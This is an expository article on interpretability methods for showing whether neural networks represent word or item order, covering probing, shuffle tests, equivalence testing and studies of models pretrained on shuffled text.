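# How to show that a trained model does not represent sequential order

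## What it means to say that a model does not represent order

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate vectors, called activations, in a series of layers. Later layers have access to the input only through these vectors, so researchers examine them to learn what a trained network represents.

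Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in most of what follows, single letters), and the network looks up a learned vector, an embedding, for each token. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps one vector per token and updates it through attention, which mixes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors into each one. An average does not depend on the order of its inputs. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) shows that if nothing marks position, rearranging the input vectors only rearranges the output vectors in the same way. A common remedy is to add a position embedding to each token embedding, with one vector for "first place", another for "second place" and so on. Causal attention, used in many language models, can also convey order because each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.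 *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports that such models learn absolute position even without position embeddings.

### Two networks and one list

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to take in a list of one to six capital letters and output a list. In their recurrent networks, an encoder takes in the letters one at a time and ends with a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. The tasks included copying, where the correct output for Q M Z C is Q M Z C, and alphabetising, where it is C M Q Z.

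These four letters have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. The copying task demands a different answer for each, the alphabetising task the same answer for all. What the 24 lists share is their multiset, the letters with their counts, and order information is whatever tells them apart. A copying network that gets its answers right must have order in its 64 numbers, because the decoder has nothing else to go on. Of the alphabetising network it is tempting to say that it does not represent order, and that can mean at least five things:

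- The data hold no useful order signal (the data claim). The right answer depends on the letters alone, so knowing their arrangement does not help to predict it.
- The input features do not carry order (the input claim). If a script turns every list into 26 letter counts before the network receives it, Q M Z C and C Z M Q arrive as the same row of numbers.
- Nobody can recover order from the activations (the absence claim).
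- Order is in the activations but does not affect the output (the disuse claim). The 64 numbers might record that Q came first while nothing in the decoder responds to that record.
- The output does not vary with order (the invariance claim).

The word "represent" has weaker and stronger senses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its uses across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels: a state may carry information, carry it in a form the system could use, or actually have its effect downstream. Machine learning researchers often mean only the first and weakest. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter proposal by Harding, that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the model uses that information in the task. An alphabetising network could represent order in only the weak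 sense if its activations carried information about order that it did not use.

### Three of the claims as equations

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the list, so that $x_1$ is Q, and $\pi$ for a permutation, a rule for rearranging the $n$ places. If $\pi$ swaps the first two places, $\pi x$ is M Q Z C. With $f$ for the whole network, from list to output, the invariance claim is

$$f(\pi x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

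A perfect alphabetiser is invariant to order, meaning that $f(\pi x) = f(x)$. A perfect copier instead satisfies $f(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$, so rearranging the input rearranges the output in the same way. This property is called equivariance. Dufter and colleagues derive it for the transformer without position information, although they call it invariance. An equivariant transformer keeps the order of its input only in the arrangement of its output vectors, so shuffling those vectors removes it.

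The absence claim is

$$I(\text{order};\, h \mid \text{multiset}) = 0.$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen place, such as the encoder's 64 numbers, and $I(A; B \mid C)$ is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$ when $C$ is already known. When all 24 orderings of Q M Z C are equally likely, it ranges from 0 to $\log_2 24$, about 4.58 bits. Conditioning on the multiset matters because letters and order can be correlated in the data. If lists containing a Z tended to run backwards through the alphabet, activations that held only the letters would still help predict the order. The quantity also depends on the input lists. If a copying network receives only alphabetically ordered lists, it is zero, because the letters then determine the order.

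For the disuse claim, split the network at $h$ and write $g$ for everything after it, so that $f(x) = g(h)$. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes an operator that changes a property inside a hidden state from a value $z$ to another value $z'$. Taking the arrangement as the property, the claim becomes

$$g(h_{z \to z'}) = g(h),$$

where $h_{z \to z'}$ is $h$ with its order information altered and everything else left alone, and the equality holds for every pair of arrangements of the same letters. (The claim also needs $h$ to hold some order in the first place; otherwise there is nothing to alter.) "Everything else left alone" is the hard part in practice, since nobody knows beforehand which directions in a 64-dimensional space carry order.

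### Which claims follow from which

The input claim implies absence, and absence implies invariance, at least for the orderings that the test inputs contain. The reverse implications do not hold. If the network receives only letter counts, no layer can recover the arrangement, because processing can at best preserve information, as Baker and colleagues put it. The second implication also requires that everything on its way to the output passes through $h$. This is true of the 64-number vector but not of one token's vector in a transformer, because information about order can reach the output through the other tokens' vectors.

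A model's output can be invariant to input order even if the model represents that order. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to alphabetise letters, and these networks come close to invariance, with average accuracy above 0.99 in three of the four architectures. To see what the activations held, they replaced each encoding with a vector built from a simple formula and checked whether the decoder still gave the right answer. A formula that gives every letter the same mark, wherever it stands, worked reasonably well. For most architectures, though, a formula that marks each letter's place worked better, which they take as a sign that the encodings still capture order to some extent. This isn't very surprising, because storing the letters in their places is a sensible first step towards sorting them.

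The data claim implies even less, because a causal transformer's activations can carry information about position without any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe, meaning a separate model trained to predict a property from activations, could predict a token's position in an untrained causal transformer with random parameters and random input vectors. The probe did better with more layers. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) measured how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two other tokens. In untrained networks, the proportion was 0.47 to 0.49 for the bare embeddings, which is about chance, and at least 0.97 after one layer of causal attention. The data claim also doesn't guarantee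 that a model's output is invariant to order. One of McCoy and colleagues' alphabetising architectures averaged 0.973, and a network that sorts Q M Z C correctly but gets Z C Q M wrong has an output that varies with order, even though order has no bearing on the right answer.

Disuse and invariance are equivalent if an experimenter replaces the *whole* of $h$ with the activations from another ordering, because the output is then the output for that ordering. If the experimenter edits only part of $h$, neither implies the other. For example, an alphabetiser might store M's place twice and, at a later layer, subtract one copy from the other. On real lists the difference is always zero and the output never varies with order, but editing one copy may make the answer wrong. A network that copies its input might instead keep a second copy of M's place as a backup. Editing the first copy then changes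 nothing, even though the output depends completely on order.

Experiments have shown that activations can contain information that has no effect on a model's output, although the clearest demonstrations concern properties other than order. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count shapes in an image. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count from the vectors of single objects with over 90% accuracy, but activation patching (copying those vectors into a run on a different image) did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet patching flipped the prediction. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in text. On trials where a language model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer identified the right answer 73.9% of the time in one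 test setting, 37 times the chance rate.

### Strict absence is rare in language models

Read literally, the claim that a model does not represent order is almost always false for causal decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model almost surely gives different prompts, including reorderings of the same tokens, different vectors at the last token. In outline, the proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters always separates the two prompts. Gradient descent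 with standard step sizes then never moves the parameters into the measure-zero set in a finite number of steps.

For Q M Z C, this means that the 24 possible orderings produce 24 different vectors, so $h$ carries the full 4.58 bits of information about order, whatever the training task was. Among about 5 billion pairs of prompts compared on real models, no pair produced the same vector.

Collisions can still occur if two position embeddings are set exactly equal by hand and the other weights suppress every other trace of position. Coarse rounding can also cause them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with activations rounded to 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The theorem also does not cover McCoy and colleagues' letter networks, which have a different design.

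The theorem that different prompts produce different activations rules out the literal claim that a language model lacks order, but the differences may be very small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart, and the theorem doesn't establish whether later layers can use such a small difference. Baker and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for those who hold the key. In practice, then, a claim that order is absent has to specify what kind of decoder cannot recover order from the activations and how much data that decoder was trained on.

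### Order is several variables

So far "order" has meant the complete arrangement, but a network may represent only some aspect of it. The table shows five such aspects for the list Q M Z C and for its reverse.

| Order variable | Q M Z C | C Z M Q |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Q 1, M 2, Z 3, C 4 | Q 4, M 3, Z 2, C 1 |
| Position from the right | Q 4, M 3, Z 2, C 1 | Q 1, M 2, Z 3, C 4 |
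| Precedence (which of two comes first) | Q before M, Z and C; M before Z and C; Z before C | all six relations reversed |
| Adjacency (which letters are neighbours) | Q–M, M–Z, Z–C | the same |
| Distance | 1 between neighbours; 2 for Q–Z and M–C; 3 for Q–C | the same |

A network that represented only the distances between items could not distinguish a list from its reverse, so the 24 orderings of four items would reduce to 12 distinguishable pairs. The network would still represent a good deal of information about order, but a test for which of two items comes first would detect none of it.

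One variable about order can give no information about another. Suppose the activations encode only whether Q comes before M. Q comes before M in 12 of the 24 orderings, and the two letters are neighbours in 6 of those. They are also neighbours in 6 of the 12 orderings where M comes before Q. A test for whether Q and M are neighbours would therefore perform exactly at chance on this network, however much data it used, even though the activations hold one full bit of order information.

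McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists. All ten scored 100% on lists they had not seen in training, so they must have represented order. A formula that marked each letter's place counting from the right imitated their encodings well. A formula that counted from the left, which is also a natural way to describe a list, imitated them poorly. Someone who had tried only the left-to-right formula might have concluded that the networks had no clear code for position. The two counts could be told apart only because the lists varied in length. For example, C is last in both M Z C and Q M Z C, but it is third from the left in one and fourth in the other. If every list had four letters, one count would always be five minus the other, so any encoding that contained one would also contain the other.

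### Why a negative needs a stated scope

The claim that a network does not represent order is a universal negative, covering every order variable, layer, input and signal strength. A single positive finding refutes it. Failed searches cannot prove it, however many there are, so a proof is possible mainly when the network's input or construction excludes order from the start, as with the letter counts.

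A researcher can defend a narrower statement that names the model, the layers, the inputs, the order variables and the size of effect that the evidence excludes. For the alphabetising network, the statement might be that in these ten trained copies, on lists of four different letters in all 24 orderings, the encoder's final vector carries less than 0.1 bit about which of two letters came first. This may not hold for an eleventh copy, for an earlier layer, which may contain information that the final vector has lost, or for lists of six letters, which the network may process differently. To support the figure of 0.1 bit, the researcher also has to show that the test had enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a signal of that size if there is one. Limiting the amount of information in $h$ does not limit its effect, so the disuse claim needs a different measure, such as the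 share of answers that change when an experimenter alters the order information.

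## What equal performance on shuffled sequences shows

The easiest way to check whether a model uses order is to shuffle its input and see whether its score falls. If the score stays the same, the result is a performance null, a finding of no difference between a condition with order information and one without. Whether the null shows that the model ignores order, as people often assume, depends on when the input was shuffled, what counted as a right answer and how many items were tested.

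The choice of right answer matters even for the letter networks. Suppose an experimenter shuffles Q M Z C into Z Q C M and gives it to the copying network. If Z Q C M counts as the right answer, the shuffled list is just another list to copy, so the network scores as well as before even though it must hold the complete order. If Q M Z C remains the right answer, accuracy drops to about 1 in 24, the chance that a random shuffle leaves the list unchanged. An unchanged score is therefore evidence that a network does not represent order only if the right answer stays fixed while the arrangement changes.

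### Shuffling at test time, in training, or in both

Many shuffle tests take a model trained on ordered data and shuffle only the test inputs. If the score doesn't change, that supports the claim that the model is invariant to order, at least on average and for those inputs. A drop is harder to interpret, because it could occur either because shuffled sentences carry less information than ordered ones or because they are unlike the training data.

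Shuffling the training data as well removes the unfamiliarity of shuffled inputs, but it produces a different network. If this network performs as well as one trained and tested on ordered data, then a network of this kind can do the task without order, which is close to the data claim. The result doesn't show whether the network trained on ordered data uses order. If the experimenter shuffles the training data but tests on ordered inputs, equal performance means only that the network didn't need ordered examples to reach the same score. It may still have learned order from traces that the shuffling left behind.

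Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, ran all the combinations on one task. They took BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to rank passages by their relevance to a search query. The score, NDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant passages come near the top of the first ten results.

| Fine-tuning data | Test data | NDCG@10 |
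|---|---|---|
| ordered | ordered | 68.95 |
| ordered | shuffled | 51.78 |
| shuffled | shuffled | 66.71 |
| shuffled | ordered | 65.33 |

The ordinary ranker lost 17 points when its test inputs were shuffled, so its output clearly depends on order. But a ranker fine-tuned and tested on shuffled text came within about 2 points of the ordinary ranker's score on unshuffled text, so the task needs order much less than the 17-point drop suggests. Someone who ran only the second experiment might conclude that BERT rankers ignore order, which is false of the ordinary one.

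O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, turned the retraining design into a measure. They trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text to predict the next token, and varied only what happened to a block of 512 earlier tokens. Let $L$ be a model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. The share of usable information that shuffling removes is then

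$$A = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}},$$

where the three losses come from models trained with the block shuffled, with it intact and without it. At $A = 0$ the shuffling cost nothing, and at $A = 1$ the block might as well not have been there. Shuffling all its words removed 41% of the usable information for predicting the next 256 tokens and 84% for the 256 after that. Shuffling whole sentences, with the words inside each left in order, removed only 17% and 14%. Unfamiliar input can't explain these losses, because each model trained on the kind of text it met in the test. But they measure what such models can get out of order when trained to, and a model trained on ordered text might get its predictions differently.

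Shuffling sometimes makes little difference because the model hardly uses the part that was shuffled. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, found this with SWAG, a dataset in which a model reads an opening sentence and picks one of four endings. Shuffling the opening sentence had little effect, even on models they had trained to reject shuffled text. A model could pick the right ending 60% of the time without the opening sentence, compared with 25% by guessing. Deleting the shuffled part is a useful check, because if deletion changes performance little, the order within that part could not have had much effect either.

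Al-Negheimish and colleagues also retrained BERT models with an extra answer, "invalid", for shuffled inputs. One of their tasks was MNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from another sentence, called the premise. The original model was about as accurate when the premise's words were shuffled as when they were in order. After retraining, the model labeled 99% of the shuffled examples invalid and only about 1% of the ordered ones. Retraining changed the network, so this result doesn't settle what the original model represented. But it does show that the original model's similar accuracy on shuffled and ordered premises wasn't due to a limit of the architecture or its pretraining.

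### What average accuracy hides

Compare a model's answers on $n$ items in order and the same $n$ items shuffled. Let $b$ be the number it gets right only in order, and $c$ the number it gets right only when shuffled. The difference in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

If shuffling changes the model's answers from right to wrong on 50 of 1,000 items and from wrong to right on another 50, the accuracy difference $\Delta$ is exactly zero, even though the result changed on a tenth of the items.

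Averaging over models can hide changes in the same way. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks* tested two language models on puzzles about which witnesses to believe, with the witnesses' arguments in order and then shuffled.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling raised GPT-4o's score by 8.14 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16.48. "No" was the right answer more often than "yes", and GPT-4o answered "yes" less often when the arguments were out of order, so its gain had little to do with better reasoning.

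A sharper measure is the share of individual predictions that change between $x$ and $\pi x$, which also counts switches from one wrong answer to another. If the model samples its answers at random, some predictions will also change between two runs on the same input, so only changes beyond that baseline count as an effect of order.

Predictions can also stay the same while the probabilities behind them move. If $p$ is the model's output distribution for $x$ and $q$ its distribution for $\pi x$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

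$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q),$$

with $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it can't exceed 1 bit. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on an ordered question and 0.6 on the shuffled one. The answer is "yes" both times, but the divergence is about 0.09 bits.

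Both measures still depend on which items the experimenter picked. The most demanding items are pairs that contain the same words but have different correct answers, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" when the question is who got hurt. For the letter lists, the question could be whether Q comes before M in Q M Z C and in M Q Z C. A model whose output doesn't vary with order gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so the share of pairs with both answers right is zero, however well it guesses from the words or letters.

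### Testing for equivalence

Rau and Kamps also fine-tuned a ranker without position embeddings. It scored 66.34 against the ordinary ranker's 68.95, and they described the two as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But an ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A small or noisy experiment will often fail to detect a real difference.

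An equivalence test puts the burden the other way round. Before looking at the results, the researcher fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the researcher may reject this assumption, and claim equivalence, if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

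$$-\delta \;<\; \hat\Delta - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \;<\; \delta.$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE is its standard error, or how much the measurement would typically vary from one sample of items to another. When the same $n$ items appear in both conditions and a share $d$ of them change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

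Suppose $d = 10\%$, the margin is 1 point and the measured difference is zero. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1 point and the interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64. This extends beyond the margin, so even identical scores don't establish equivalence. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.32 points and the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.52, which is inside the margin. A researcher needs about 8,600 items to have an 80% chance of passing this test when the true difference is zero.

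Passing the test shows only that the accuracies are close. In this example, shuffling changed whether the model answered correctly on one item in ten. Unless random sampling explains those changes, the model's output depends on order, so the invariance claim is false and testing more items won't make it true.

*LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) illustrates both problems. It describes a language model that picks machine learning methods and settings for a new dataset. To check whether the order of the prompt mattered, the study randomly shuffled it twice for each of 22 datasets. The mean difference in the ranking score was −1.86 points (p = 0.153), which the paper took as consistent with robustness. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.26 points and a 90% interval from −4.0 to 0.3. This interval would show equivalence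 with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2.

Both versions were random shuffles, so neither had a systematic advantage, and the average difference should be near zero even if every choice the model made depended on order. Adding more datasets would not have fixed this problem. The spread of the 22 differences is more informative. Their standard deviation was about 5.9 points, which combines any effect of order with any randomness in the model's answers.

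### Pretraining on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known null result of this kind in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that learns to fill in hidden words during pretraining, its first stage of training. They pretrained one model on ordinary books and Wikipedia articles, and another on the same text with the words of every sentence shuffled so that no word kept its place. For other versions, they shuffled blocks of two, three or four words. For comparison, they also trained one model without position embeddings on ordered text, and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency.

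They then fine-tuned every model on tasks with normal word order, mostly from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The fully shuffled model came out only 3.3 points below the ordinary one on average, and the model trained on shuffled four-word blocks only 1.3 points below. On PAWS, where a model has to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same, the fully shuffled model scored 89.7% and the ordinary one 94.5%. The model without position embeddings managed 57.2%, hardly better than a network that had no pretraining at all. (The results on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, varied too much between training runs to mean much.)

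Sinha and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The tasks might not need order, or the models might learn what they need about order in fine-tuning. To separate these, they shuffled the fine-tuning data and the test data too. These are the accuracies of the ordinarily pretrained model:

| Fine-tuning data | Test data | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | ordered | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| ordered | shuffled | 68.1 | 62.2 |
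| shuffled | ordered | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| shuffled | shuffled | 80.0 | 65.2 |

On MNLI, shuffling only the test data lowered the score by 18 points. Training on shuffled examples recovered 12 of those points, so most of the loss was due to unfamiliar input. On PAWS, it recovered only 3 of the 32 lost points, so the model needed order for that task. The fully shuffled model reached only 73% on PAWS when its fine-tuning data was shuffled, so it must have learned most of what it needed for the task during fine-tuning.

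The null result was therefore about shuffled pretraining followed by plenty of fine-tuning on ordered text. Without fine-tuning, the gap was large. When a distracting noun stood between the subject and a missing verb, the ordinary model preferred the correct singular or plural form 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was misleading here too, because it counts any preference for the right form as correct, however small. On sentences with four distracting nouns, the model trained on random words scored 76% and the shuffled model 62%, although the average difference between the random-word model's probabilities for the right and wrong forms rounded to zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore also reported the differences in probability, and the random-word model ranked last on that measure.

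They also checked for a weakness in their shuffling. They had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length were rearranged in the same way, and a model might have learned to undo this. A new model trained on text shuffled with varying seeds scored about the same on most tasks. Undoing a fixed rearrangement is therefore unlikely to explain the GLUE scores, but this check did not test whether other traces of order had survived.

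### The 2022 reanalysis

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested whether the same pretrained models represent word order. They left the models unchanged, fed them ordinary sentences, and trained linear probes on the final layer's vectors. One probe predicted which of two words came first, and another predicted a word's position.

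| Pretraining | Precedence accuracy (10,000 training examples) | Position, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| normal text | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| shuffled text | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| normal text, no position embeddings | 50.2% | 0.03 |

Chance accuracy is 50% for precedence, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in position that the probe accounts for. So the model pretrained on shuffled text contained a lot of order information, even though it nearly matched the ordinary model on GLUE.

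It is less clear how much of this order information the model learned. Some of what the probe found may be the input's position embeddings carried through the layers. An untrained network with position embeddings would have helped separate this carried-over information from what the model learned, but the comparison's three models do not include one. The position embeddings provide better evidence of learning. In the shuffled models, the embeddings of nearby positions had come to resemble each other in a regular way, and the model tended to attend to adjacent tokens even in its earliest layer. Neither pattern should arise from text with no trace of order.

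Ravishankar and colleagues traced the pattern to three leaks. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces called subwords, and the largest leak arose because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them. The pieces of a word therefore stayed next to each other in the right order. If a tokeniser splits "bleach" into "b", "lea" and "ch", every shuffled sentence containing "bleach" has those three tokens in a row, correctly ordered. To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled before and after splitting, and found more structure in the position embeddings when the text was shuffled first.

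A random shuffle also leaves some neighbouring words together. If all orderings of $n$ words are equally likely, each originally adjacent pair stays adjacent and in order with probability $1/n$. On average, that preserves one pair in four for a list like Q M Z C and one in twenty for a twenty-word sentence, so short sentences keep the largest share of their original word pairs.

Some structure remained even when the shuffling came after splitting, because of sentence length. Short sentences tend to contain different words from long ones, and only sentences of at least thirty tokens have a thirtieth position, so a position embedding helps to predict which words are likely. To isolate this effect, Ravishankar and colleagues trained one model on random words drawn from different distributions for short and long sentences, and another on random words from a single distribution. Only the first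 model's position embeddings developed a regular structure.

They also tried harder tasks. On two of them the shuffled model lost little, 1.75 points on average. On six others, which include reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, the mean gap was 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", for example, working out who "he" is depends on who explained the theory to whom. The gap was especially large on ReCoRD, a reading task that leaves out items a model could solve from word associations alone. Accuracy there fell from 72.8% to 60.4%.

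Sinha and colleagues can still claim that pretraining on ordered sentences adds little to GLUE scores once a model has been fine-tuned on ordered sentences. Their broader conclusion, that statistics about which words occur together largely explain the success of pretraining, is weaker than it looked, because the shuffled text also contained some order. The reanalysis shows that the shuffled models had some information about order in their activations, despite the null result on GLUE. It does not establish that the models used this information on GLUE, since a probe can find information that has no effect on the output.

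### Shuffle tests on recent language models

Tests on newer models have mostly found that order matters. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input almost always lowered accuracy, with larger drops for long inputs and smaller ones for short multiple-choice questions. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 1,319 school mathematics problems in Hindi and Malayalam, where much of a sentence can be rearranged without changing its meaning. They reordered the phrases without splitting them. In Hindi, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples, accuracy fell by between 4 and 31 points. GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest of the six on the original problems, fell from 84.0% to 73.6%.

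The reordering did not change the right answers, so an ideal solver would have given the same answers to both versions, but these models did not. This may again be partly because the word order was unfamiliar, since written Hindi usually puts the verb last. Some reordered problems may also have been harder to understand, because the researchers relied on another language model to group the words and check the quality of the results.

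The most striking recent null concerns the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected such reasoning from three models, shuffled it and had the same model complete a sentence beginning "Thus, the answer is". They state that shuffling the lines lowers accuracy by less than half a point across all three models and all three subjects. These are their results for competition mathematics (AIME) and programming problems (CodeElo), in per cent:

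| Model | AIME, original | AIME, lines shuffled | CodeElo, original | CodeElo, lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 55.9 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 63.5 | 61.0 |

Accuracy on the programming problems fell by 2.5 to 9.6 points, so the general claim doesn't hold. The mathematics scores are close, but the test is too small to show that they differ by less than half a point. It used 300 pieces of reasoning, and even if shuffling had changed the correctness of only 1% of the answers, the 90% interval for the difference would extend almost a full point either way. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 300 pieces cover only 30 problems.

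Chen and colleagues checked that the models needed the reasoning. Without it, accuracy in mathematics dropped to between 0% and 4%. But the finished reasoning usually contains the answer, and a model can find it there whatever order the lines are in. The other results fit this explanation. Shuffling individual tokens, which breaks up longer numbers, reduced accuracy to between 1% and 16%, and masking the digits reduced it to zero. The null result in mathematics therefore concerns reading off an answer, and working one out may depend much more on order. In programming, the answer is itself a sequence of lines, which may be why shuffling reduced accuracy more there.

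Requiring a model to produce the order itself leaves less room for such shortcuts. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled fixed expressions that have a single conventional order and asked language models to explain and restore them. The models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order, which a test scoring only the explanations would have missed.

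## Whether order reaches the model through data, input features and architecture

A network can learn to use order only if order helps to predict the target, survives preprocessing and can affect the network's computation. If a network scores the same on shuffled sequences, the reason may be that one of these conditions fails. A researcher can check all three without examining the trained network's activations.

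### The order signal in the data

Write $Y$ for the target, the thing the model has to predict. The useful order signal in a dataset is the number of bits that order adds to a prediction of $Y$ when the items are already known:

$$I(Y; \text{order} \mid \text{multiset}) = H(Y \mid \text{multiset}) - H(Y \mid \text{sequence}).$$

Each $H$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the quantity after the bar is known. If all 24 orderings of Q M Z C are equally likely, the signal is zero for alphabetising, 4.58 bits for copying, and 0.81 bits for answering whether Q comes first, which it does in 6 of the 24 orderings.

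The signal can also be small because a model can infer the order from the items themselves. Given the words "a", "ate", "bone", "dog" and "the", most people would reconstruct the sentence except for which article goes with which noun. Ou, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *On the Role of Pre-trained Language Models in Word Ordering*, trained networks to put shuffled sentences back in order. The pretrained transformer BART scored 56.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original sentence on a scale of 0 to 100, and a smaller transformer trained from scratch scored 39.5. A model that does well on shuffled text may therefore have reconstructed part of the order from the words, so its score doesn't show that order is irrelevant to the task.

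### Why a gap between models is only an estimate

For real data, nobody knows the two entropies in the formula. The usual substitute is to train the best available order-aware model and the best available order-free model on the same data and compare their losses. The order-free model might receive only item counts, or a fresh random shuffle of each sequence every time it appears in training. The shuffle has to be random because a deterministic shuffle keeps all the order information in a different form. *Mission* (2024) contrasts random shuffles with deterministic ones, in which, for example, every sequence of five tokens is rearranged in the same way.

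On average over new data, a model's loss in bits is at least the true entropy. If $\varepsilon$ is the excess, then

$$L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{aware}} = I(Y; \text{order} \mid \text{multiset}) + \varepsilon_{\text{free}} - \varepsilon_{\text{aware}}.$$

Suppose the true signal is 0.3 bits, the order-free model falls 0.1 bits short of the best possible prediction, and the order-aware model, which has more to learn, falls 0.4 bits short. The measured gap is then zero. If the two shortfalls were swapped, the gap would be 0.6 bits, twice the true signal.

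Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, provide a case where the true difference is known to be zero. They trained 27 GPT-2 models, in three sizes, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. A third of the models received the tokens in their normal order, a third in reverse, and a third in an arbitrary order that was the same for every 1,024-token stretch of text. By the chain rule of probability, a text is equally probable whichever end the calculation starts from:

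$$P(\text{QMZC}) = P(\text{Q})\,P(\text{M} \mid \text{Q})\,P(\text{Z} \mid \text{QM})\,P(\text{C} \mid \text{QMZ}) = P(\text{C})\,P(\text{Z} \mid \text{C})\,P(\text{M} \mid \text{ZC})\,P(\text{Q} \mid \text{MZC}).$$

The same holds for any other fixed order, so perfect models of all three kinds would have the same perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (in natural-log units), and it equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average loss.

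In the trained models, perplexity was slightly lower for forward models than for backward ones, by about 0.2 standard deviations of the text-by-text differences in the smallest size and 0.7 in the largest. Models trained on the rearranged text did much worse, by more than 2 standard deviations in every size. Rearranging the text lost no information, so the whole gap came from how hard the rearranged text was for GPT-2 models to learn. Luo and colleagues link this gap to attention. In the early and middle layers, the models trained on rearranged text spread their attention more evenly than the others did.

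Details of the setup can also produce a gap between the forward and backward losses. Without a start token, a forward model never predicts Q and a backward model never predicts C, so the two losses cover different parts of the text. Luo and colleagues find this fault in several earlier comparisons, including *Mission*. Retraining the tokeniser on reversed text, as some studies did, causes a similar problem because the two models receive different tokens.

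One measure, usable information, makes the dependence on models part of its definition. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, it measures how much information a specified family of models can get from an input, and it equals ordinary mutual information only when the family contains every possible function. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applied this measure to SNLI, which, like MNLI, is a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. For every model tested, the shuffled tokens alone held most of the usable information. For BERT, they provided between 0.98 and 1.22 bits depending on the answer, out of a maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally common answers.

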